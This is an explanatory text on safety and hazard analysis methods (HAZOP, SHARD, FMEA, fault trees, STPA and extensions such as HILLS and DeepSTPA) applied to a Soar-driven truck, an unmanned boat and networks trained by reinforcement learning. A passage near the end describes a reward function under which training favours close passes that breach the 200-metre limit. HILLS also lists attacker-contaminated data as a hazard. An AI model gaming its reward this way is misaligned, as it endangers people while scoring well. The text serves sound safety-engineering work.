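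Pumfrey adapted HAZOP for computer systems as SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), which examines information flows instead of pipes. Its guide words are omission, commission (an unwanted message), early, late and value. For each deviation, the analysts record the possible causes, the effects, any detection or protection already in the design, and either a justification for leaving the design unchanged or a recommendation to change it.

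In a trial at British Aerospace Airbus, an engineer applied SHARD to a partly completed design and found a problem that the project team had discovered only in rig testing. The analysis cost less than 4% as much as the redevelopment that followed. Pumfrey says this one discovery distorts the figures, and the cost of the analysis was broadly in line with that of other methods.

SHARD is still used, for example in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), which applies it to a two-armed robot that supports patients during breast X-rays. The paper rewords the guide words for robots, so that commission includes moving without a valid trigger, and also uses Leveson's method, STPA. Many of the hazards it identifies involve no failed component and come from bad timing, premature actions and misread system states, all of which can also occur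 in a decision cycle.

In one pass through the truck's decision cycle, there are four flows to examine. Sensor data enters working memory, rules match against it, preferences go to the selection procedure, and a command goes out to the motors. Four of the guide words, with "spurious" for commission, give the following deviations:

| Flow | Omitted | Spurious | Late | Wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
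| Percept to working memory | The network misses a person | A shadow enters memory as a person, and the truck brakes hard | The position is half a second old | Memory holds 20 metres when the person is 12 metres away |
| Rule match | The braking rule tests for "pedestrian", but the network wrote "cyclist" | An over-general chunk fires | The rule needs a result from a substate that is still running | The rule works out the stopping distance of an empty truck |
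| Operator preference | Nothing ranks braking above swerving | A chunk learned in an empty lane favours swerving in a busy one | The preference for braking arrives after Soar has selected "carry on" | A learned reward estimate rates swerving too highly |
| Command | Soar selects braking, but no rule applies it | An old "accelerate" command stays in memory and goes out again | Output waits while a long series of rules fires | The truck brakes at 30% instead of fully |

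Several of these would also occur in a conventional braking controller, but others depend on how Soar works. For example, if nothing ranks braking above swerving, Soar reaches an impasse, and the truck keeps moving while Soar resolves it. At five metres per second, the truck travels two and a half metres during half a second of deliberation. The analysts would probably recommend a hand-written rule that always prefers braking when a person is within stopping distance. This analysis takes an afternoon and leads to that useful recommendation more directly than the fault tree or the FMEA would have.

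Pumfrey acknowledges that guide words suggest some deviations that cannot happen and almost certainly miss some that can. SHARD also provides no evidence about the finished system, and its conclusions lose much of their value if the implementation departs from the design. When an agent learns in service, the causes and effects in the table change, even though the four flows stay the same.

### When every part works as designed

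Suppose the truck slows down when a person comes within ten metres and speeds up again when the person is further away. A worker walks beside it at about that distance, so the truck repeatedly brakes and accelerates until its load slides off and lands on someone. The sensors were accurate, every rule fired when its author intended, and every command was on time and of the right size.

An FMEA would not include this accident, because no part failed. An engineer who had already thought of the problem could add it to a fault tree, but would not find it by asking which component failed. HAZOP has a similar gap. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes HAZOP's underlying assumption that a problem can arise only when something deviates from the intended design.

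SHARD does slightly better because it requires analysts to describe the intended behaviour of a flow, and ask whether it is safe, before they apply any guide word. However, no guide word helps them answer this question, and a single flow may well be safe. For example, braking once for a person ten metres away is safe, but doing so repeatedly with a loose load is dangerous. Analysts cannot assess a chunk this way because nobody has written down what it is intended to do.

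Car makers have found the same gap in their standards. Rami Debouk of General Motors explains in the Journal of System Safety that the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning behaviour but not hazards of nominal performance, such as those caused by an incomplete specification or a sensor's limits. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers these hazards under the term "safety of the intended functionality".

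*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) includes an expert assessment of which methods cover this kind of hazard. HAZOP and STPA have published extensions for it. The assessment found no such application of FMEA or of the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which models how ordinary variations in linked activities can combine into an accident. It did not evaluate how well the extensions work.

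### Guide words for a trained network

Qi and colleagues developed one such extension, HILLS, for systems with machine-learning components. Its main idea is to run a separate HAZOP at each of three levels, because a single one would be too complex.

- At the system level, the team studies hardware, software and data links, much as in an ordinary HAZOP.
- At the machine-learning lifecycle level, it studies the steps by which people built the model, such as collecting data, labelling it and choosing the training settings.
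- At the inner level, it studies the network itself. For a model of up to five layers, each layer is a separate item. For a larger one, the team groups the layers into blocks by function.

Some of the old guide words need new meanings. "Less" used to mean too little water or additive, and now means too little data. Qi and colleagues also add five words: wrong, invalid, incomplete, perturbed (when an attacker has altered the data) and incapable (when nobody can label part of the data).

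The published HILLS example covers the perception of an autonomous underwater vehicle that has to find a dock and steer itself in, using a camera that feeds an object detector. At the system level, "no action" led to an erratic trajectory, because currents push the vehicle about while it does nothing. One cause was a camera that had stopped sending data. The remedies included adding an acoustic guidance system as a second sensor and keeping the greatest safe distance when the vehicle is uncertain.

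Misclassification was another cause. The analysis listed possible reasons for the detector's mistake at the lifecycle level, not the system level. People may have labelled the images wrongly or left some incomplete, or an attacker may have contaminated the data. Qi and colleagues call these latent hazards because they cannot cause a mishap until they affect something at the system level. At the inner level, they found causes such as an unsuitable setting in a pooling layer, which condenses an image and can discard information the detector needs.

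The lifecycle level is the most useful part because it connects a hazard in the water to a mistake made during development. The inner level is less convincing. Some of its entries are general advice about training networks, such as choosing a suitable learning rate, and it is hard to say which accident they would prevent. Qi and colleagues also did not compare HILLS with an ordinary HAZOP by a second team, so the case shows that the method is workable but not how much it adds.

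The levels are also hard to connect. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for shared guide words, so that "no localisation" at one level could explain "no action" at another. They concede that this fails when two experts choose different words for the same problem. They also sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with a probability on each link, but its numbers are illustrative, and they leave its practical use as an open challenge. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes a related method, DeepSTPA, which builds on STPA instead of HAZOP.

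Engineers could extend HILLS, which was not designed for rules that an agent learns from a single episode, by adding a level for chunking whose items are the steps by which Soar builds a chunk. The guide word "incomplete", applied to the reasoning in the substate, suggests a chunk that lacks a condition about people in the next lane. "More", applied to the step that replaces names with variables, suggests a chunk that matches too many situations. Engineers could analyse the mechanism once, before the truck has learned anything, but they would still have to decide what to do about each chunk that forms.

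### Looking for hazards in the training data

Carter and colleagues, in the Journal of System Safety, propose a data hazard analysis. They argue that teams often judge a training set by counting its examples of each kind, which does not show which gap could kill someone. In its simplest form, the analysis is an FMEA in which the "parts" are the attributes and sources of the data, and the failure is that one of them is missing or wrong.

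The analysis starts from the system's hazards and the data requirements. Before collecting any data, the team asks how the absence of each data attribute would affect the trained model and, in turn, the system, so that it can address the dangerous gaps first. It then checks the finished dataset against the list of attributes. The team can fill a gap with synthetic images or add a safety requirement elsewhere in the system, and it reports any remaining gap to the certification authority.

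Their worked example, CV-HAZOP, is the long list of computer-vision hazards. It pairs each location in the vision process with a guide word and records the consequence and the risk. For the truck, applying "part of" to a person would lead the team to look for images of people half hidden by containers and, if they found only a few, to take more.

Applying FMEA to the data set is probably its best use on a learned component, because an engineer can list a data set's parts. But the effect of a gap in the data on a neural network is much harder to predict than the effect of a stuck valve. Carter and colleagues leave columns for the expected effect on the model and its probability to be added to the example.

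### Four methods on one braking system

Sun, Li and Zio (2021), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, applied all four methods to automatic emergency braking, which detects objects on the road, warns the driver and then brakes by itself. They judged the methods with the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, a model from information systems research that explains why people adopt a new tool by factors such as expected benefit, effort and available support. They found advantages in each method and discussed combining them. Citing this comparison, Qi and colleagues say HAZOP is easier to carry out and to explain to others than STPA, which is partly why they built on HAZOP.

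Acceptance matters because engineers will not find hazards with a method they avoid, but it does not show how many hazards each method can find. Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a similar collision avoidance system. Of the 22 hazards from STPA, 11 had no counterpart in the FMEA, and of the 21 failure modes from FMEA, eight had no counterpart in the STPA results. They concluded that the two methods deliver similar results, although STPA gave more detailed causes and FMEA ranked the risks.

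The overlap is smaller than that conclusion suggests, and a project that used only one of the methods would have missed much of what the other found. One person did the STPA and another, with long industrial experience, did the FMEA, so some of the difference may come from the analysts.

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) had 21 students apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. The students covered more kinds of software safety requirements with STPA, but took longer. None of the three systems had a controller that learns.

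### Sensors, actuators and interfaces

A defender of the older methods can reply that most of the truck lies outside the cognitive architecture. Engineers have catalogued for decades how brakes, batteries, radios, laser scanners and wiring fail.

Guide words can help analysts find hazards and choose safeguards without depending on how a machine makes its decisions. *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, by Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat, applies them to a quarry where driverless haulers work alongside loaders and crushers, covering the messages between machines as well as the sensors. The guide word "late" identified a loader position that arrives after the hauler needs it, so the hauler may come too close to other machines. "Incorrect" identified a wrong travel path, which could send a hauler into an area where people are working. For a hauler that loses its satellite position,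 the paper recommends the laser scanner as a backup.

Industry has kept the older methods too. The German car industry association's guide, VDA (2025), has chapters on FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP alongside STPA. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), engineers at the driverless-taxi company choose among fault trees, FMEA and STPA depending on the system. The company developed its own hazard analysis method for the software that decides how the car behaves, which is the part of a Waymo car most similar to the truck's agent.

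Fault trees are also the natural way to check the safeguards around an agent. Suppose engineers add a simple device that cuts the truck's power when its own scanner detects something too close. The truck hits a person only if the agent chooses wrongly and the device fails, which is an AND gate. Since nobody can estimate the probability that the agent chooses wrongly, the engineers can assume that it always does and set p_agent to 1. If the device fails once in 10,000 demands, this branch of the tree contributes at most 0.0001 per encounter, whatever the agent has learned. The device's failure probability has to be estimated for the conditions in which the agent is likely to go wrong, including heavy rain. A device that took its readings from the agent's working memory could not achieve this failure probability.

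## Analysing the agent as a controller with STPA

Fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP are weak on accidents in which every part works as intended. Leveson's method, STPA, starts from how the system is controlled. It is based on her accident model STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an accident as a failure to keep the system's behaviour within safe limits. The cause may be a broken part, a missing requirement, a controller's false belief or a bad interaction between two sound parts.

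The handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018) sets out four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards, draw the system as a set of control loops, identify commands that would be unsafe, and work out why a controller might give them. The method suits a Soar agent well because the agent, like any controller, takes in readings, keeps beliefs and issues commands.

Suppose a Soar agent steers an unmanned boat that surveys the seabed beside a shipping lane. A radar tracker puts the positions of other vessels into working memory. An autopilot turns the agent's commands into rudder and engine movements, and a supervisor on shore watches several boats at once.

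### Losses, hazards and a time budget

A loss is anything the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. For the boat, the team might list three:

- L-1: Someone dies or suffers an injury.
- L-2: The boat or another vessel suffers damage.
- L-3: The survey fails.

The team then lists the hazards. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten. They warn against hazards that name a component, such as "radar failure", because these narrow the search too early. They also warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the hazard is supposed to define what unsafe means. Two hazards for the boat, with the losses they could cause, are:

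- H-1: The boat comes within 200 metres of another vessel [L-1, L-2].
- H-2: The boat enters water that is too shallow for it [L-2, L-3].

The team inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "the boat must stay at least 200 metres from other vessels". The team also writes constraints for when prevention fails. For example, if the boat comes within 200 metres of another vessel, something must detect this and act to avoid a collision.

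The numbers in H-1 determine how long the agent has to decide. Suppose the radar detects other vessels at 1,500 metres, and the boat and a ferry approach each other at 15 metres per second. Once commanded, an avoidance manoeuvre takes 40 seconds to stop the two vessels getting closer.

Time until the boat breaches the limit = (1,500 − 200) / 15 = 86.7 seconds

Time left to decide = 86.7 − 40 = 46.7 seconds

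In the worst case, the closing speed does not fall until the manoeuvre ends, so the ferry comes 600 metres closer in those 40 seconds. The agent must therefore give the command before the ferry comes within 800 metres.

### Drawing the control structure

The control structure is a diagram with commands running down and feedback running up. On the boat, the supervisor has authority over the agent, the agent over the autopilot, and the autopilot over the rudder and engine. An arrow means only that the design includes a way to send the command. Analysts do not assume that the command will arrive or be carried out.

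Leveson and Thomas use a controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. The agent is responsible for keeping 200 metres away from other vessels, so it needs to know their position, course and speed, and how old those figures are. If the tracker sends a position without the time of the measurement, the analyst can see from the diagram that the time is missing before looking for unsafe commands.

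Each controller in the diagram has a process model and a control algorithm, which chooses its commands. These terms map onto a Soar agent as follows:

| STPA term | In the Soar agent | On the boat |
|---|---|---|
| Process model | Working memory, including facts retrieved from long-term memory | The ferry is 1,200 metres away and closing |
| Control algorithm | Production rules, preferences and the fixed selection procedure | Turning to starboard is better than slowing down |
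| Control action | A command sent in the output phase | Start the avoidance turn |
| Feedback | Readings that arrive in the input phase | A new radar track |
| Second controller, which changes the control algorithm | Chunking and reinforcement learning | Add a rule about ferries |

The match is not exact, because some rules only draw inferences, which help maintain the process model but do not choose commands. Working memory also holds goals and, inside a substate, the predicted results of manoeuvres the agent is comparing. For each belief, an analyst should therefore check which rule or sensor produced it, and whether a rule could treat a predicted position as a real one.

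Drawing learning as a second controller lets the team analyse it with the same four steps. Learning controls the agent's set of rules through the commands "add a rule" and "change a reward estimate". The diagram shows two gaps in chunking. Chunking receives the reasoning from a substate but no feedback on how the new rule performs at sea. It also has no command for withdrawing a bad rule, so a person has to do that. Reinforcement learning gets feedback, but only on what the reward measures.

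### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas recognise four types: the controller withholds a needed command, gives a harmful one, gives one at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues one for too long or stops it too soon. The table applies these types to one command from the agent and one from chunking.

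| Type | The agent: start the avoidance turn | Chunking: add a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The agent does not turn when a vessel is due to pass within 200 metres [H-1] | No rule forms after a decision that used numeric preferences, so the agent has to deliberate again in a faster encounter [H-1] |
| Given | The agent turns towards a shoal or into the path of a third vessel [H-1, H-2] | The new rule favours holding course and has no condition about third vessels [H-1] |
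| Wrong time or order | The agent starts the turn when the other vessel is closer than 800 metres [H-1] | An untested rule comes into use in the middle of an encounter [H-1] |
| Wrong duration | The agent ends the turn before the other vessel is clear [H-1] | Does not apply, because adding a rule is a single event |

An unsafe control action needs a stated context because designers would never include a command that was always unsafe. The context must describe the true state of the world, not the agent's belief about it. A statement such as "The agent holds course because it wrongly believes the ferry will pass behind" mixes the unsafe action with one of its causes, and could lead the team to overlook the others.

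Analysts list an unsafe action even if a safeguard exists. The shore supervisor might notice the ferry and take over, or might be watching another boat. Leveson and Thomas add that nobody would design a controller to give unsafe commands just because a backup was available.

### How the agent could turn too late

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how a hazard could occur. Some explain why a controller would give an unsafe command. The controller may have failed physically, its control algorithm may be flawed, another controller may have given it an unsafe command, or its process model may be wrong. Others explain why a safe command might have no effect or the wrong effect.

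Leveson and Thomas give the example of aircraft brakes that engage automatically on landing. On a wet runway, the wheels may skim over the water and turn too slowly for the sensors to register a touchdown. The brake controller then does not apply the brakes, because its process model still represents the aircraft as airborne.

For the boat, the team might take the late turn and find these scenarios:

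The tracker confirms a contact only after several radar sweeps, so the ferry's position reaches working memory 30 seconds late. By then the ferry is 1,050 metres away, and the agent has 16.7 seconds left to decide. Rules propose turning and slowing down, but the preferences do not settle the choice, so Soar reaches an impasse. A Soar decision normally takes a small fraction of a second, but resolving the impasse in a substate may require simulating many manoeuvres or waiting for a chart lookup. If this takes 20 seconds, the agent starts the turn at 750 metres and comes within 150 metres of the ferry, even though the tracker, the rules and Soar have all worked as designed.

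**A rule based on the stored distance.** A programmer writes a rule that starts the turn when the distance in working memory falls to 800 metres. If that distance is always 30 seconds old, the ferry is 350 metres away when the rule fires. It could reach the boat in 23 seconds, but the turn takes 40 seconds.

While the ferry is still far off, the agent concludes that the ferry will pass behind and stores this conclusion in the top-level state. When the ferry then changes course, Soar does not withdraw the conclusion, so the agent may go on treating the ferry as harmless even though the radar correctly reports its new course.

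In an earlier encounter in open water, the agent worked out that it could safely slow down and wait, and chunking stored that choice as a rule. The rule fires again beside the shipping lane, where waiting uses up the time needed for a turn. Leveson and Thomas list control algorithms that become inadequate over time as a cause of unsafe control actions, and a new chunk can make the agent's algorithm inadequate even if the older rules stay the same.

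A command can take effect too slowly even when the agent decides in time. In this scenario, heavy seas lengthen the manoeuvre to 55 seconds. With a track 30 seconds old, the agent would have had only 1.7 seconds to decide.

Google had an outage in 2021 that resembles the scenarios with old tracks. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes a program that reduces the computing quotas of services that consistently use less than their allowance. The program received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low, and calculated a new quota to match. The system held the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it did not notify anyone that the change was pending. It then applied the new quota and caused a major outage. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that Google's engineers often understand the feedback path less well than the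 control path. A team building the boat could easily make the same mistake by spending months on the steering rules and hardly any time on the age of the tracks.

### Requirements for the boat

The scenarios lead to one requirement on the total time. If *a* is the age of the track, *d* the time the agent takes to decide, *m* the length of the manoeuvre and *v* the closing speed, then:

a + d + m ≤ (1,500 − 200) / v

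At 15 metres per second and with a 40-second manoeuvre, the track's age and the decision together can take at most 46.7 seconds. The team might allow 10 seconds for the track and 15 for the decision, and keep the other 21.7 as a margin for rough seas. It could then write more detailed requirements:

- The tracker must send the time of each measurement, and the agent must correct the distance for the track's age.
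- A track must reach working memory within 10 seconds of detection.
- If the agent has not chosen a manoeuvre within 15 seconds, a hand-written rule must choose one for it.
- No learned rule may override that hand-written rule.
- The agent must reconsider stored conclusions about a vessel whenever its track changes.

These requirements also need analysis. A default turn to starboard could put the boat on a shoal, which the table of unsafe control actions already lists, so the hand-written rule has to account for the chart. The rule also needs a reliable clock in working memory, or it may never fire.

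The closing speed also affects how long the agent has to decide. At 25 metres per second, the boat would reach the limit in 52 seconds. The manoeuvre takes 40 seconds and the track may be 10 seconds old, so the agent would have two seconds to decide. The team therefore needs to know how fast vessels travel in the lane, and may have to improve the radar's range or limit the boat's own speed. If a speed limit reduced the closing speed to 10 metres per second, the agent would have 60 seconds to decide, even with a 30-second-old track.

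### An extension for systems that adapt

The standard STPA handbook does not explain how to draw a controller that changes another controller. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) provides guidance for self-adaptive systems, which change their own behaviour or structure while running. It separates the managed system, which does the work in the outside world, from the managing system, which monitors the managed system and changes its configuration. According to Diemert and Weber, analysts using most earlier methods looked for causes only in the managed system and assumed that the managing system would carry out its changes correctly.

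Diemert and Weber's managing system follows MAPE-K, a common design in which a monitor, an analyser, a planner and an executor share a store of knowledge. They treat these four components as controllers and the knowledge as the controllers' shared process model.

The first step of STPA stays the same. To build the control structure, analysts use a reference diagram and seven modelling steps for adapting it to a real system. The diagram includes probes, which carry data to the managing system, and effectors, which apply its changes. It can also include a higher controller, such as a person who changes the system's goals.

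Diemert and Weber then add a step in which analysts classify each adaptation by its effect on safety. The class determines the minimum that analysts must consider when they look for unsafe control actions and loss scenarios.

| Type of adaptation | What the managing system does | What analysts must consider, among other things |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Non-interference | Changes nothing that affects a safety-critical function | Whether a probe could disturb such a function, for example by using up processor time |
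| I: Static assurance | Picks from a fixed set of options that are safe in all conditions | Whether it could apply an option from outside the set, perhaps because of corrupted data |
| II: Constrained assurance | Picks from a fixed set of options that are safe only in certain conditions | Whether it could misjudge the conditions or rely on old data |
| III: Dynamic assurance | Uses options that engineers could not list or prove safe in advance, and assesses them while running | Whether its goals could conflict, or a fail-safe change could come too late |

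Diemert and Weber tried the method on a water heater, a wireless sensor network that alerts security staff, and an unmanned underwater vehicle called UNDERSEA. The vehicle adjusts its speed and sensor settings as conditions change, and its adaptations are Type III because it generates its options while running. The analysis of the vehicle started from three hazards (coming too close to terrain, missing data and inaccurate data) and produced 45 unsafe control actions, 60 loss scenarios and 50 mitigations.

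In one scenario, a sensor starts taking readings more slowly, and a probe reports this correctly. But the knowledge store's model of how speed affects the sensors is inaccurate. The analyser uses it to pick a speed that is too high, so the vehicle speeds up and records inaccurate measurements. Like the boat, the vehicle makes a bad decision because part of its process model is wrong.

The three examples show that analysts can use the method, but Diemert and Weber did not compare it with ordinary STPA, so the examples do not show that it finds more. They also did not have separate analysts repeat the work, and they limit the method to design-time analysis of systems that follow MAPE-K.

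Soar does not follow that design, because chunking has no monitor or planner. The boat's team would need its own diagram, but could still use the classification. If the agent switched between hand-written rules for harbours and for open sea, the adaptation would be Type II. Chunks that affect collision avoidance would be Type III, because nobody can list them in advance. A Type III system is supposed to assess each option before applying it, but Soar does not assess chunks before using them, so the team would have to add an assessment step or switch chunking off. If the tracker used a neural network, the team could also consider extensions such as RL-STPA and the DeepSTPA method from *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*.

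### Does STPA find more?

Published comparisons of STPA with traditional methods do not all agree. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison STPA found all the causal scenarios that traditional methods found, and many others, at much lower cost. But in Sulaman and colleagues' comparison, FMEA found problems that STPA missed. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner found that students took longer with STPA, though they limit that finding to analysts with little or no experience. They found no significant difference in how easy the methods were to understand or use.

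*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a more realistic trial, carried out for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Specialists from the FAA, NASA, the European and Brazilian aviation regulators and the UN's civil aviation agency learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already gone through the standard safety process. The organisers then compared the results of both analyses with problems found in service that neither group had known about. The specialists found real flaws that the earlier teams had missed. Most of them also believed that STPA would have caught the automation and human-factors problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice.

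Withholding the known problems from the analysts was a good precaution, but the comparison was still biased towards STPA. A flaw that surfaces in service has usually escaped the standard process, so these cases cannot show how often that process would catch something STPA misses. Much of the evidence is the participants' own judgement, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook.

Google's pilot gives a better idea of the effort involved. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a 2021 report by Falzone and Thomas on two engineers who worked part-time for five months. They found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement is easier to make after the incidents have happened, and the people making it had a stake in the method. Google has since used STPA on some of its most complex systems. Falzone and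 Treynor Sloss report that each analysis took some engineer-weeks, and that the work identified hundreds of scenarios, which Google mitigated before they caused an outage.

Overall, the evidence supports using STPA, especially for software and feedback problems, but it does not support dropping the older methods. Similarly, the aviation guidance document AIR6913 describes STPA as a "supplemental lens" to the established process, as quoted by Thomas (2025) in *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance*. None of the comparisons involved a controller that writes its own rules, so the case for using STPA on a Soar agent rests mainly on how well the method's concepts fit it.

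### Dependence on the analyst

Two teams could draw different control structures for the same boat and find different hazards. Diemert and Weber concede that they cannot rule out widely different results from different analysts. Google found it very difficult to teach people to draw a useful control structure in a two-day workshop, and finding the right level of abstraction was a major challenge. On the boat, "the agent steers" would be too vague to reveal the problem with impasses, while a diagram of every production rule would be too large to analyse.

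Experience and talent do not guarantee success with STPA either. MIT's *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (2026) describes a government-funded project that spent several years applying STPA to a high-consequence information system. Its engineers were highly educated and experienced, but the project was not producing the results its sponsors expected. An influential supporter inside the organisation helped start an audit to decide whether the project should continue, change direction or pause.

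The auditors worked from SAE J3307, a 2025 standard that defines the steps and deliverables of an STPA. Such a standard partly answers the objection because reviewers can use it to check whether a team followed the method, but it cannot ensure that the team thought of the right scenarios.

STPA's defenders can also point out that other methods have the same weakness. NASA's *Scoping, tailoring, and abstraction refinement in the hazard assessment process* (2024) describes hazard analysis, including both HAZOP and STPA, as "a guided human enumeration". Leveson and Thomas say that some mistakes have little effect. For example, analysts who draw a command as feedback will miss a problem with it when they look for unsafe control actions, but should find the problem when they examine the feedback. This later check does not help if the analysts leave the arrow out altogether.

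### Too many scenarios and no probabilities

The 60 scenarios for the underwater vehicle were only a sample. Diemert and Weber recorded one or two for each unsafe control action because the number of possible combinations grows quickly. A full analysis of a working vessel, with its supervisor, communications and maintenance, would be much longer, and someone would also have to read the results and act on them.

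STPA's defenders reply that the links from scenarios to losses let a team set priorities. According to Mylius, a team can pick one loss and pursue only the unsafe control actions that could cause it, although it still needs a detailed control structure. A small analysis can also be useful. MIT's *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes an analysis of a programme that selected AI training materials for staff. It took three people about an hour a week for four months, or around 50 person-hours. The presenters found it accurate but "not exhaustive", which is easier to accept for such a programme than for a boat near a ferry.

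Ranking scenarios by the losses they could cause is of limited use when most could kill someone. The team would also like to know how likely each scenario is, but STPA does not provide probabilities. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people do not fail at random as hardware does, so assigning them a failure probability would be misleading. Mylius makes a related argument about advanced AI, for which there is little data and expert judgement may be the best evidence available.

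These arguments are convincing for the agent's rules but weaker for the rest of the boat. The team can measure how often tracks arrive 30 seconds late, how long impasses last and how many ferries pass each day. The first loss scenario is urgent if late tracks turn up every afternoon, but may be less pressing than other work if they turn up once in ten years. The team can use STPA to identify what to measure, then use the figures in a fault tree or simulation.

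### Whether the list is complete

Slides published by USENIX (2025) describe STPA's output as a comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss. Leveson and Thomas make a narrower claim, that the four types of unsafe control action are "provably complete". This is plausible, since a controller either gives a command or withholds it, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration.

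STPA's four types of unsafe control action are a complete set, but the team still has to think of the contexts in which an action would be unsafe, and it may miss some. For example, a tug may be towing a barge on a cable several hundred metres long. If nobody on the team thinks of this, the analysis will omit the case in which the agent steers between the tug and the barge, even though that case belongs to one of the four types.

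Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, addressed part of the problem. He wrote that people had so far applied STPA without a rigorous procedure, and proposed a formal one that software could partly automate. Analysts describe each context as a combination of values for variables such as distance, visibility and water depth. They then check every combination, both for giving the command and for withholding it. With six variables of three values each, the boat's team would check 3^6 = 729 contexts for giving the turn command and the same 729 for withholding it. Thomas offers rules and logical simplification to make the resulting tables manageable. The procedure can cover every combination of the variables the team chose, but it cannot identify variables the team left out, such as the presence of tow cables.

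Learning makes the list of scenarios harder to complete, because the team cannot write one for every chunk the agent might form. But the team can constrain the learning mechanism. For example, it could require that chunking add no rules about collision avoidance while the boat is at sea.

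## Extending STPA to trained neural networks

The boat's analysts found most of their loss scenarios by reading the agent's rules and working memory. Suppose the team replaces the rules with a neural network trained in simulation to choose manoeuvres. The losses, hazards and unsafe control actions stay the same, because a late turn is dangerous whatever kind of controller makes it. But the analysts get stuck at the last step of STPA, which is to explain why the controller would turn late. The control algorithm now consists of perhaps several million weights, and no analyst can point to the ones that encode "turn when a vessel is within 800 metres".

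The process model is just as hard to find in a trained network. An analyst can compare a distance stored in Soar's working memory with the true distance. A network may encode the distance too, but the analyst does not know where, or whether the network uses it.

The problem is smaller when the network only handles perception. If it finds vessels in the radar picture and Soar rules choose the manoeuvre, analysts can write "the network misses a small wooden boat" as a scenario and trace the effects through readable rules. They still can't explain why the network misses the boat, so they can require a certain detection rate from the network but can say little about its design.

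Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) point out in *RL-STPA* that networks that choose actions are also hard to analyse because they turn sensor readings directly into motor commands, and nothing inside them corresponds to a separate command such as "start the avoidance turn". There are too many combinations of readings and motor commands for an analyst to examine them all.

### What 31 studies left out

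Yi Qi, who led the work on HILLS, also led *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a survey of how engineers had applied STPA to systems with learned parts. The survey began with 144 papers, of which 59 did more than mention STPA in passing. Removing duplicates and papers that did not really combine STPA with learning left 31, dated from 2015 to 2023.

Eleven of the 31 were about road vehicles, and the others included ships, cranes and a smart television. Seventeen modified STPA, often by joining it to another method such as fault trees. Only two modelled the system's development as well as its operation, and both dealt with the combined safety and security of autonomous vehicles. None analysed the inside of a component, so a neural network was always a single box in the diagram.

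Qi and colleagues argue that information from operation is normally enough to find the causes of failure in a traditional system, but not in a learned one. The claim about traditional systems is doubtful, since the wrong constant that led to the loss of the Milstar satellite was also introduced during development. But they are convincing about learned systems. If a network misses wooden boats because the training images contained none, a diagram of the autonomous vessel at sea will not show that omission.

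The survey may understate how much work existed. Its search terms did not include "neural network", and it omits the 2022 analysis by Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, which covers an aircraft's neural-network controller bounded by run-time assurance. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) has since added guidance by interpreting each step of STPA for machine-learning systems and extending the losses beyond death and damage to other harms these systems can cause.

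### DeepSTPA and the developer as a controller

Qi and colleagues proposed DeepSTPA to fill both gaps. It keeps the steps of STPA but greatly expands the control structure, adding loops for the stages of development and for the layers of the network.

The published example of DeepSTPA is an automatic emergency brake that uses deep reinforcement learning. For each action the brake could take, a network estimates the total future reward, and the brake normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Developers prepare a simulated environment and a reward function, then train the network, evaluate it and deploy it in the car. DeepSTPA treats these activities as control actions, so analysts can ask how each could be unsafe.

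This produces two unsafe control actions that an analysis of the car alone would miss. A developer may supply an incomplete reward function, for example by forgetting a secondary goal, or choose the wrong hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that training does not adjust. To help analysts find such errors, DeepSTPA divides STPA's category of harmful commands into "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete" and "perturbed". HILLS also uses all four.

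The boat shows how a reward function can become a causal factor. Suppose the developer deducts 100 points for a collision and one point for each minute of delay. A wide turn around the ferry takes two extra minutes and scores −2. Passing 50 metres away takes no extra time, and if one such pass in 100 ends in a collision, the average score is −1. Training therefore favours the close pass, even though every close pass breaks the 200-metre limit. If the developer also deducted five points for coming within 200 metres, the close pass would average −6 and training would favour the wide turn. An analyst could find this error before training by comparing the reward function with the list of hazards.

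### Causes inside the layers

DeepSTPA's other addition is to trace an unsafe control action to particular layers of a network. Qi and colleagues start with one that ordinary STPA also finds, in which the brake's network does not send the correct signal. A convolutional layer, which scans its input through a small window, may extract too little information if the window is too large or moves too far at each step. Later in the network, the action with the highest estimated reward may not be the one with the highest actual reward.

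They list four possible reasons for the bad estimate. The network may generalise poorly to new situations, or in training it may have explored too little or too much, seen too few examples, or received rewards too rarely. The remedies include more varied data and extra rewards for intermediate steps.

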